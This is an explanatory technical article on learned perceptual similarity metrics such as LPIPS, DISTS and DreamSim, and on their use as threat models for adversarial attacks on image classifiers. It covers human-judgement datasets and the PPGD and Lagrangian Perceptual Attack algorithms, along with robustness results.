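# Learned perceptual similarity metrics as adversarial threat models

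## Why replace pixel norms with a measure of human perception?

A learned perceptual similarity metric uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. Researchers who study attacks on image-recognition systems use these metrics to decide which altered images count as fair attacks. The older and still more common rule limits how much pixel values may change. It is easy to compute but matches human perception poorly, because it excludes many changes that nobody would notice and allows some that turn one object into another.

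### Attacks, threat models and adversarial training

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label such as "goldfinch" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier outputs a wrong label, although a person would still see the same thing in it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition as three conditions on a classifier F, an image x with correct label c, and an altered image x̃:

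F(x) = c,  F(x̃) ≠ c,  d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

In an adversarial example, the classifier labels the original image correctly and the altered version incorrectly, and the distance d between the two is at most some bound ε. Without the bound, the problem would be trivial because an attacker could replace the picture with any other picture, as Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*. The pair (d, ε) is the threat model. Robust accuracy under that threat model is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes.

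Most of this research assumes a white-box attacker, who has the classifier and can compute its gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error. Real attackers often know less, but a defence is weak if it works only while its design stays secret.

The standard defence is adversarial training: attack the network while training it, and train it on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed this as a min-max problem, which for a general distance d reads:

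min over θ of E [ max over x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε of L(θ, x̃, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, and L for the loss, which grows as the network's output gets worse. E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted version of each image with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even on those images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back if it has left the permitted set, and repeats. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried, and their network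 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, kept more than 89%.

Any protection this gives covers only the permitted set, so the choice of d matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set to capture perceptual similarity, but they used a pixel norm as a first approximation and left better notions of similarity to future research.

### What a pixel norm measures

A pixel norm, or Lp norm, computes the size of a change directly from the differences between corresponding pixel values:

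‖x − x̃‖p = (Σ |xi − x̃i|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is Euclidean distance. As p grows without limit, the distance approaches the largest single difference, which is L∞. L0, which the formula does not strictly cover, counts how many pixels changed. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the customary L∞ bounds are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 3% of the range) for CIFAR-10.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the case for L∞ to an argument about digital sensors rather than human vision. Sensors record brightness in discrete steps, so they cannot register a change smaller than a step. The paper calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". Pixel norms also caught on because they are convenient. A computer can evaluate one instantly and can easily pull an image back inside the bound, as PGD requires. By 2018 it was routine to assume that small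 pixel distances are invisible to people, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states without qualification that two images with a small L2 or L∞ distance "will appear visually identical". Researchers still study pixel norms, as the title of *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) shows.

Sharif and colleagues split the assumption into two conditions. A small distance is *necessary* for similarity if every pair of images that look alike has one, and *sufficient* if every pair with a small distance looks alike. Pixel norms meet neither condition, and a good threat model would need both.

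### Alike to the eye, far apart in pixels

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel. It looks the same to a viewer, but the L2 distance is large because the norm compares each pixel with whatever now occupies the same position. Along a sharp edge between black and white, a value of 0 becomes 1, the largest change possible. Sharif and colleagues report that after a slight rotation and shift of two 32 × 32 photographs, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, far above any bound in normal use.

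Uniform recolouring has the same effect. Adding 0.1 to every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph makes it only slightly brighter, yet the L∞ distance is three times the customary bound. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, explain why this change looks minor. When one function recolours every pixel, pixels that matched still match, so the photograph keeps its outlines and shading. Independent changes of the same size would show up as noise.

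Attackers can exploit both gaps, and three attacks of this kind recur as tests in later work:

- StAdv, from Xiao and colleagues, warps the image by moving pixels small distances in a locally smooth pattern.
- ReColorAdv, from Laidlaw and Feizi, passes every pixel's colour through a single function that may move each colour only so far and must move similar colours in similar ways.
- The JPEG attack, from Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, makes bounded changes to the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses to encode an image.

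There is some direct evidence that people miss the warping. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online participants an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The participants chose the warped one in 47% of trials, where 50% would mean they could not tell. (The question was about realism, though, and two images can look equally realistic without looking the same.)

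Training against a pixel norm does little to stop such attacks. Jordan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L∞ noise, and it kept 38% accuracy against that noise but 14% against StAdv. A network trained against StAdv kept only 0.4% against the noise. Kang and colleagues found that training against larger L∞ perturbations can make a network less robust to other attacks. Their score compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack, and 100 means the two are equal. When they raised the L∞ training bound from 8 to 32 (on the 0–255 pixel scale), the score against L∞ attacks rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but the average score over six attacks not used in training fell from 42.2 to 31.8.

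### Close in pixels, different to the eye

The opposite failure had received less attention when Sharif and colleagues ran their experiment. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images, choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw ordinary adversarial examples, built to fool a network. A third saw images at a similar or identical pixel distance from the originals, but built to fool people as well. For images of digits, a team member made these by hand in a photo editor, with live feedback from the network. For photographs, an algorithm lowered the structural similarity index (SSIM), a hand-designed formula that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images.

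Nobody saw two versions side by side. The reasoning was that if separate groups disagree about what an image and its altered version show, the two cannot be perceptually similar. The participants' average accuracy was as follows:

| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Built to fool the network | Built to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST digits | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels, on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
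| L2, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the digit experiment, changing fewer than one pixel in twenty was enough to make people read a different digit, and they were about as confident as people who saw the originals. An earlier experiment in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) found that people still classified 90% of digits correctly at distortions of up to 14.29%, but the algorithm that made those changes was not designed to mislead people. Sharif and colleagues were testing what the bound permits, and they say that adversarial examples in earlier papers may well have been imperceptible.

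The photograph results are weaker evidence because the bounds were loose. Sharif and colleagues used an L2 bound of 6 and an L∞ bound of 0.1, while later work on CIFAR-10, such as *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), uses 1 and 8/255. At 0.1, even the attack meant to be invisible lowered people's accuracy by 12 points. Sharif and colleagues concede that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds.

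Even with that concession, the norm fails on digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also tested the usual MNIST bound of 0.3, counting an attack as successful when more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit. Their automated method succeeded on 21% of images and manual editing on 26%. At a bound of 0.4, manual editing succeeded on 88%.

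If a change to an image alters its true class, a classifier that is robust to that change gives the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change within an L∞ distance of 0.4. The network agreed with people on 60% of their automatically altered digits, all within that distance, and on 12% of the hand-made ones, which is about chance. The guarantee still held, so the network had to keep answering "3" even after the 3 had become something else.

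Changing ε does not fix this. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, under a pixel norm, some harmless changes, such as a shift or a change of brightness, will usually be larger than the smallest change that alters an image's true class. A bound below that size leaves those harmless changes undefended, while a bound above it trains the network to ignore a real difference. In their example, pasting a pineapple over the goldfinch in a photograph produces an L2 distance of 19, the same as adding random noise that leaves the bird in plain view. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues conclude in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that perfect robust accuracy under a pixel norm may be neither achievable nor desirable.

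### Three sets of permitted changes

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi distinguish three sets of attacks, and much of the later debate is about which set a defence should target.

A *narrow threat model* permits one kind of change up to a fixed size, such as a warp, a recolouring, or a pixel perturbation within an L2 or L∞ ball. Such models are precise and easy to search, but a defender who picks one relies on the attacker keeping to it.

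The *perceptual threat model* permits every change that a person cannot notice. Let d*(x, x̃) be the true perceptual distance, or how different the two images look to people, and let ε* be the threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. The permitted set contains every x̃ with d*(x, x̃) ≤ ε*, and the threshold may vary from one image to the next. Most narrow threat models lie almost entirely inside this set, but a loose enough pixel bound also includes the altered digits that people misread.

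The *unrestricted* set drops the requirement of similarity and includes any input that people and the classifier label differently. In a visible patch attack, for example, an attacker might put a garish sticker on a stop sign so that the classifier no longer outputs "stop sign". Anyone can see the sticker, so the image lies outside the perceptual set, but people still read the sign correctly, so the image belongs to the unrestricted set. This set may matter most to a security engineer, but it is also the hardest to work with, because a person must judge what an image shows to decide whether it belongs.

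Laidlaw and colleagues aimed at the middle set, but d* exists only in people's heads. Experimenters can sample it by asking people, but an attack or a training run needs a formula it can evaluate many thousands of times. Some early attacks used SSIM, which is such a formula, but Sharif and colleagues had already found it inadequate. It gave a similarity of only 0.36 out of 1 to a horse and a slightly rotated or shifted copy of the same horse. It gave 0.89 to pictures of two different animals, higher than the 0.77 it gave to one of those pictures and a noisy copy of itself.

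A distance learned by a neural network looked more promising. Jordan and colleagues were the first to measure adversarial examples with LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a network. This let them compare different kinds of attack on one scale. Against a defended CIFAR-10 network, noise alone left 36% accuracy. Adding a slight warp cut accuracy to 23% and slightly lowered the average LPIPS distance, so the stronger attack was less visible by this measure. They also built attacks that directly minimised LPIPS while still fooling the network every time. Allowing warps as well as noise reduced the distance needed from 0.231 to 0.158.

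Jordan and colleagues used the learned distance to measure and construct attacks, but their adversarial training still used fixed limits on noise and warping. In a 2021 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Laidlaw and colleagues were the first to train a classifier against attacks bounded by the learned distance itself. They replaced d* with LPIPS and named the result the neural perceptual threat model (NPTM), in which every image within a set LPIPS distance of the original is a permitted attack.

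## How does LPIPS measure the distance between two images?

LPIPS compares two images by the activity each produces inside a convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier. Each layer of the network slides a set of small filters across the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. These numbers are the layer's activations. Early layers mostly capture brightness and colour, while later ones capture shape and structure. At each position in a layer, the activations from all the channels form a vector.

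By 2018, engineers who trained networks to generate or sharpen pictures were using distances between activations as a "perceptual loss", but it was unclear how well this loss matched human perception. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues compared such distances with hundreds of thousands of human judgements, then created LPIPS by adjusting the distances to fit those judgements better.

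### From activations to a distance

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Pass both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers (five in the case of AlexNet and VGG, two widely used classifiers).
2. At every position in every layer, divide the channel vector by its own length, so that its new length is 1.
3. Subtract one image's vector from the other's at the same position, and multiply each channel's difference by a weight.
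4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

In symbols:

d(x, x̃) = Σ over l of [ (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σ over i, j of ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗ(i,j) − ãₗ(i,j))‖² ]

Here aₗ(i,j) and ãₗ(i,j) are the unit-length vectors of the two images at row i and column j of layer l. Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width, wₗ holds one weight per channel, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel.

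Suppose a network has one layer with one position and two channels, and both weights equal 1. The first image produces the activations (3, 4) and the second produces (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so dividing each by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.08.

Suppose the second image produces (6, 8) instead. Its length is 10, so it also becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the distance is 0. The normalisation keeps the proportions between channels and discards their overall strength. If a change to an image doubles every channel at some position in a layer, that layer adds nothing to the distance there, though other layers may. LPIPS also leaves the raw pixels out of the sum, as Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) point out in *E-LPIPS*. Two different images can therefore have a very small LPIPS distance, which matters when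 someone attacks the metric itself.

### Learned weights, and the version without them

The simplest version of LPIPS leaves the network unchanged and learns only the channel weights from human data, 1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG. Zhang and colleagues did not allow negative weights, because a larger difference in a channel should never reduce the distance between two images. About half of AlexNet's weights came out as exactly zero, including 80% in the first layer and 28% in the fifth, so the calibrated distance ignores most of the early channels.

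If every weight is 1, each position contributes 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two channel vectors. In the example above, cos θ is 0.96, which again gives 0.08.

For their threat model, Laidlaw and colleagues used this unweighted version and took its square root. They divide each layer's normalised activations by √(HₗWₗ) and string all the layers together into one long vector, φ(x). The distance is then the ordinary Euclidean distance between two such vectors:

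d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

Dropping the weights removes the need for human judgements, so any convolutional classifier can supply φ, including the one under attack. The square root also lets the distance satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, note that a closely related distance violates the inequality without the root. For example, with unit vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the two short squared distances are 0.59 each, and their sum is less than the long squared distance of 2.

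Published bounds can be misleading because both versions are called LPIPS. The pair of activations in the example is 0.08 apart in the squared form and about 0.28 apart in the square-root form. An unweighted bound of 0.5 in the square-root form corresponds to 0.25 in the squared form. If the squared form also uses learned weights, no fixed conversion exists, because the weights shrink some channels more than others. Changing the network also changes the scale, because another network has different channels and may contribute a different number of layers to the sum. Laidlaw and colleagues attack CIFAR-10 classifiers within a distance of 0.5 in the square-root form, computed with AlexNet. The same bound computed with VGG would permit a different set of images.

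### The human judgements

The judgements come from the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS), which Zhang and colleagues collected online. They cut 64 × 64 pixel patches out of photographs and distorted them with 20 basic operations, such as blur, noise, colour shifts, small warps and JPEG compression, and with 308 sequences of these operations. They also trained 96 small networks to restore damaged patches, because such networks leave their own artefacts. For testing, they added the output of real software that enlarges or colours photographs, removes blur from video, or fills in missing frames.

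In the main test, a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), participants saw an original patch and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds, and BAPPS contains about 484,000 of them.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used small patches because images can be similar in different ways. In their example, a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. A small patch shows little recognisable content, so participants have less reason to weigh one kind of similarity against another.

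A smaller experiment used a same-or-different test, which leaves less room for interpretation because each question has a correct answer. Participants saw the original and a distorted patch for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. They answered "same" for 28% of the distorted patches, so most distortions were visible. Metrics that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93.

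A 2AFC answer ranks two changes but does not show whether either is noticeable. LPIPS learns its weights from these rankings through a small auxiliary network, which receives the two distances during training and predicts which patch people chose. This procedure does not tie any LPIPS value to the point at which people start to see a difference, so a threat model's bound ε has to come from a separate experiment. The BAPPS distortions also were not designed to fool a classifier, so agreement with people on those distortions does not establish agreement on attacked images.

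### Agreement scores

People often disagree about which patch is closer, so the scoring gives partial credit. If four out of five participants chose patch A, a metric scores 80% on that question for placing A closer and 20% for placing B closer. By the same rule, a typical participant scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and guessing scores 50%. A metric that always matches the majority would therefore beat the human score.

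| Distance | Synthetic distortions | Output of real software | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Network with random weights | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| VGG, unweighted | 75.7% | 62.6% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet, unweighted | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| VGG, learned channel weights | 79.4% | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| AlexNet, learned channel weights | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
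| Human | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

AlexNet with learned weights closes about three-fifths of the gap between L2's score and a human's. Most of that gain comes from the network itself, since the unweighted version scores less than a percentage point lower. This supports Laidlaw and colleagues' decision to omit the weights, at least for AlexNet. Kettunen and colleagues repeated the test with their own code and got similar figures of 68.7% for VGG and 70.1% for SqueezeNet, a very small classifier.

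Zhang and colleagues suggest that networks trained to classify photographs can also predict which images look similar because perceptual similarity is a by-product of learning to predict important structure in the world. In support of this, networks trained on unlabelled images, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, scored about as well as classifiers. A network with random weights barely beat L2, so the architecture alone does not explain the result.

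Training the whole network on human judgements improved the metric on some kinds of change but made it slightly worse on others. When Zhang and colleagues retrained all of AlexNet on BAPPS instead of only the channel weights, its score on synthetic distortions rose from 78.7% to 80.6%, but its score on the output of real software fell from 65.3% to 64.3%. That should worry anyone who plans to use a learned metric on adversarial images, which differ from both.

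BAPPS is still in use. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses it as a benchmark for low-level similarity, and a model in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) scores 68.8% on it. The latter paper says metrics score lower on BAPPS than on a similar dataset partly because BAPPS has only five answers per question, while the other dataset has up to 40.

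### SSIM and DISTS

SSIM, which dates from 2004, did no better than L2 on BAPPS, and its formula helps to explain why. It compares small windows at the same place in two images:

SSIM = [(2μxμy + c₁) / (μx² + μy² + c₁)] × [(2σxy + c₂) / (σx² + σy² + c₂)]

The μ terms are the average brightness of each window, σx² and σy² are the variances, and σxy is the covariance, which measures whether the two windows get brighter and darker in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Each fraction equals 1 when the windows match, and the final score is the average over all windows. A slight shift or rotation barely changes the average brightness but can sharply reduce the covariance, because each pixel is now compared with a different one. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for geometric distortions, which BAPPS includes.

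LPIPS also compares images position by position, so it can misjudge how similar two textures look. *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of grass. People judge another crop of the same lawn to be closer to the original than a heavily compressed copy is. LPIPS and SSIM both rank the compressed copy closer, because the blades of grass in the new crop are in different positions.

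Their alternative, Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS), applies the two SSIM fractions to the channels of a VGG network. Averages and covariances run over the whole image instead of small windows:

D(x, y) = 1 − Σ over all channels of (α · l + β · s)

For each channel, l compares the two averages and s uses the covariance. A channel's average does not depend on where its activations occur, so l stays high when one patch of grass replaces another. The weights α and β add up to 1 over all channels. Ding and colleagues fitted them to human ratings of image quality while minimising the distance between crops from the same texture.

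DISTS also includes the raw pixels as an extra layer, so two different images can never have the same representation. An experiment to show why this matters started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to reduce the distance to a target photograph. Minimising LPIPS recovered most of the photograph but left some visible artefacts, whereas minimising DISTS recovered the photograph.

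On BAPPS, DISTS scored 68.9% and LPIPS 69.2%, although only LPIPS was trained on that dataset. The two metrics differed much more on textures. Ten people ranked altered versions of ten textures by similarity to the original, and the rank correlation with their answers was 0.91 for DISTS, 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM.

This tolerance is a drawback in a threat model, though. Two crops of the same pebble beach look alike at a glance, but a viewer who compares them can see that the stones are in different places.

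### DreamSim, and why similar does not mean indistinguishable

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) designed DreamSim to measure what they call mid-level similarity, which covers layout, pose and content. It lies between low-level properties, such as blur or noise, and high-level ones, such as whether two pictures both show a kitchen. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets of pictures, each from a single prompt (for example, for one kind of flower). Online participants then made the usual 2AFC choice. Over ten rounds, the researchers discarded every triplet on which anyone dissented, and they named the remaining set of 20,019 triplets NIGHTS.

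The metric itself joins the outputs of three large vision networks. DINO learned from unlabelled images, while CLIP and its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Fu and colleagues adjusted fewer than 1% of the parameters, with a training rule that penalises the metric unless the picture people chose is closer than the other by a fixed margin. Agreement with people on NIGHTS was as follows:

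| Metric | Agreement on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| PSNR (a measure of squared pixel error) | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 57.3% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 70.7% |
| DISTS | 86.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the BAPPS scores. Filtering removed four-fifths of the NIGHTS triplets, including all those on which people disagreed, so a perfect metric would score 100%.

The table does not show that DreamSim defines a better perceptual threat model, because such a model permits changes that people cannot notice, and NIGHTS consists mostly of changes that they can. Fu and colleagues ran a same-or-different test on NIGHTS pictures, showing each for half a second with another picture in between. Even under those conditions, participants mistook only 20.4% of the altered pictures for the originals. Two pictures can be the most similar pair in a set and still be easy to tell apart,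 such as photographs of two different dogs in the same pose.

Similarity also differs from imperceptibility because it depends on which aspects of the images the viewer attends to. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) builds this into a metric by letting the user name the relevant aspect in words. Imperceptibility involves no such choice, because two images that people cannot tell apart look alike in every respect. A metric of imperceptibility has to be sensitive to faint changes of any kind, including those that leave layout, pose and content unchanged.

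DreamSim loses its lead on ordinary faults such as noise and compression. Fu and colleagues tested metrics on TID2013, a collection of photographs with such faults, and measured a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.84 for LPIPS and 0.81 for DreamSim. The order depends on the version of LPIPS, since Ding and colleagues got 0.67 for the VGG version on the same collection.

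## How is an attack kept within a learned distance?

Under the neural perceptual threat model, an attacker looks for the altered image x̃ that solves this problem:

max over x̃ of L(f(x̃), y), subject to ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier under attack, y is the correct label, and φ(x) is the long vector of normalised activations that LPIPS compares. Laidlaw and colleagues define the loss L as the classifier's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the correct class, so L is positive whenever the classifier gets the image wrong. The problem has the same form as under a pixel norm, but the limit now depends on a neural network, which rules out the usual way of solving it.

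### Why ordinary PGD does not work

With a pixel norm, PGD can easily find the step that raises the loss most and then return the image to the permitted set. Under an L∞ bound, the best step moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and PGD clips any pixel value's total change to at most ε. Under an L2 bound, the best step follows the gradient, and PGD scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer.

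These shortcuts work because the permitted set is a cube or a ball. Both shapes are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it, and every image outside a convex set has exactly one nearest image inside. The set permitted by an LPIPS bound may not be convex, because the network can bend its boundary in complicated ways. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes the sets permitted by distances other than pixel norms as often complicated and non-convex. An image outside such a set may have several nearest images inside, and there is no formula for finding any of them.

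A distance can weight some changes more heavily than others without causing this trouble. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) measures a change δ with a fixed linear transform that picks out patterns by position and frequency. The limit is δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where M is a fixed matrix, so the permitted set is an ellipsoid, a ball stretched in some directions. An ellipsoid is convex, and the best step is proportional to M⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss. LPIPS has no fixed M because the network's sensitivity to each pixel changes with the image.

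### Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent

Laidlaw and colleagues adapted PGD by treating the network as linear over short distances. For a small step δ,

φ(x̃ + δ) ≈ φ(x̃) + Jδ

J is the Jacobian, a table that records how fast each coordinate of φ changes with each pixel value. The LPIPS length of a small step is therefore about ‖Jδ‖, and the step changes the loss by about gᵀδ. The best step of LPIPS length η solves:

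max over δ of gᵀδ, subject to ‖Jδ‖ ≤ η

A longer step in a good direction always gains more, so the best step uses the whole allowance and lies on the boundary, where ‖Jδ‖ = η. At the best point on the boundary, the gradient of the loss must be parallel to the gradient of the constraint. Otherwise the attacker could slide along the boundary and gain more. The gradient of ‖Jδ‖² is 2JᵀJδ, so for some number λ:

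JᵀJδ = λg, and therefore δ = λ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g

Choosing λ so that the step has length η gives the final formula:

δ* = η · (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖

This is the ellipsoid's formula with JᵀJ in place of M. The attack recalculates the step at each new image.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the distance is ten times as sensitive to the first as to the second. J then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and JᵀJ has 100 and 1. Suppose also that the loss gradient is (1, 1), so both pixels matter equally to the classifier. The best step is proportional to (0.01, 1), which puts almost all the change into the second pixel. With an allowance of 0.1, this step raises the loss by about 0.10, while a step along the plain gradient with the same LPIPS length raises it by about 0.02. In general, the formula puts most of the change where it affects the classifier a lot and the metric very little.

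For a real network, the matrices are too large to handle directly. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) applies the AlexNet version of LPIPS to 64 × 64-pixel images, which produces a vector of 31,872 coordinates. Each image has 12,288 colour values, so J has about 392 million entries. For a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, JᵀJ would have nearly 23 billion entries.

Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) avoids building these matrices. It solves JᵀJδ = g with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an estimate of δ step by step and only ever needs the product of JᵀJ with a single vector v. The attack gets this product in two stages:

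1. Nudge the image slightly in the direction v and see how much φ changes. Dividing the change by the size of the nudge gives approximately Jv.
2. Use backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, to multiply the result by Jᵀ.

Each product requires one forward pass, which runs an image through the network, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five iterations, so the direction is approximate. An exact answer could take as many iterations as the image has colour values. PPGD then rescales the step to LPIPS length η.

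### Pulling an image back inside the bound

After each step, the image may lie outside the bound, because the linear approximation has errors and because many steps that are each small enough can together exceed the bound. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of bringing the image back inside it.

*Bisection* searches the straight line between the original image and the altered one for a point where it crosses the boundary of the allowed distance. The line must cross because the original is inside the bound and the altered image is outside. The method tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains a crossing, and repeats this ten times. It is simple and reliable, but it shrinks every part of the change by the same factor, including parts that fooled the classifier while adding little to the distance.

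*Newton's method* looks for a permitted image close to the altered one. If r is the amount by which the distance exceeds ε, the update is:

x̃ ← x̃ − (r + s) · ∇r / ‖∇r‖²

This method moves the pixels in the direction that reduces the distance fastest, using a linear approximation to calculate how far to move them. The small constant s, set at 0.01, puts the target slightly inside the bound. If the bound is 0.5 and the image is at a distance of 0.6, the first update aims for 0.49. The method usually needs two or three updates. It is not guaranteed to find the nearest permitted image, but it can keep more of the useful changes than bisection does.

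### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), lets the image leave the permitted set during the search but charges a penalty for it. It maximises:

L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the bound, so the attack can use the full distance allowed. Beyond the bound, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess distance, at a rate set by the weight λ.

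The right weight λ varies from image to image. If λ is too small, the penalty is too weak to keep the image within the bound, and if it is too large, the penalty dominates as soon as the image crosses the bound. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and runs a full series of gradient steps. If the image ends up outside the bound, LPA multiplies λ by ten and continues. It runs five rounds, so λ can reach 100. If the final image is still outside, LPA projects it back.

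LPA also measures its steps in LPIPS. It scales the gradient to length 1, measures the LPIPS distance produced by a short move in that direction, and uses the result to set the length of the real step. The steps start at ε and shrink to a tenth of that by the end of each round, so the attack explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. Unlike PPGD, LPA follows the ordinary gradient of its objective, so it needs neither JᵀJ nor conjugate gradients.

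Both attacks require a lot of computation. With the 40 steps that Laidlaw and colleagues used for testing, and a separate network to measure distance, PPGD with bisection needs about 800 forward passes per image and LPA needs about 600.

Training attacks images repeatedly, so it needs a method that takes much less computation. Fast-LPA makes a single run, usually of ten steps, and raises λ from 1 to 10 during it. Ten steps take 21 forward and 11 backward passes if the classifier also supplies the distance, compared with 10 of each for ordinary PGD. Fast-LPA also skips the final projection, so some of its images break the bound. This makes it unsuitable for testing a classifier, though it can still produce useful training images. The stated training bound is also lower than the effective one. On CIFAR-10, training without projection at a bound of 0.4 gave results close to those of training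 with projection at 0.5.

### Self-bounded and externally bounded attacks

In a *self-bounded* attack, the classifier under attack also supplies φ. In an *externally bounded* attack, a separate network such as AlexNet supplies it.

An external network makes comparisons fair by giving every classifier the same limit, whereas the limit in a self-bounded attack changes from one classifier to the next. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet as the external network in their main tests for this reason, and because its distances agreed best with what people reported seeing.

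They compared the two kinds of attack on a ResNet-50, a widely used type of classifier. It had learned to recognise ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 of the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, through perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which trains a classifier on Fast-LPA's images. Without any attack, its accuracy was 72.6%. Under attack, it was as follows:

| Attack | Projection | Self-bounded, ε = 0.25 | Bounded by AlexNet, ε = 0.5 |
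|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | Bisection | 43.3% | 45.2% |
| PPGD | Newton's method | 49.7% | 28.7% |
| LPA | Bisection | 39.6% | 4.2% |
| LPA | Newton's method | 53.8% | 2.4% |

With LPA and Newton's method, accuracy was 53.8% in the self-bounded column and 2.4% in the other. The columns use different bounds on different scales, so this gap is not good evidence that self-bounded attacks are much weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues chose bounds of 0.25 for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for AlexNet because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. This conversion is rough, since over a set of attacks on CIFAR-10 the average distance was 1.13 by AlexNet and 0.88 by a PAT-trained ResNet-50, a ratio of only 1.3. The two bounds in the table may therefore permit sets of very different sizes.

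The classifier also has an advantage in the self-bounded column because it was trained on self-bounded attacks with the same bound of 0.25. The AlexNet column tests it against a limit that was not used in its training.

Measured robustness also depends on how well the attack searches. If an attack finds nothing, a better one might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. At the same self-bounded limit, LPA reduced accuracy to 39.6% with bisection but only to 53.8% with Newton's method. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 39.6%, and at least 14 points of the 53.8% are due to a failed search. With AlexNet, Newton's method worked better for both attacks.

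The 2.4% figure does not have this weakness, because it is already close to zero. This classifier has almost no robustness within an AlexNet distance of 0.5, which its self-bounded scores did not show.

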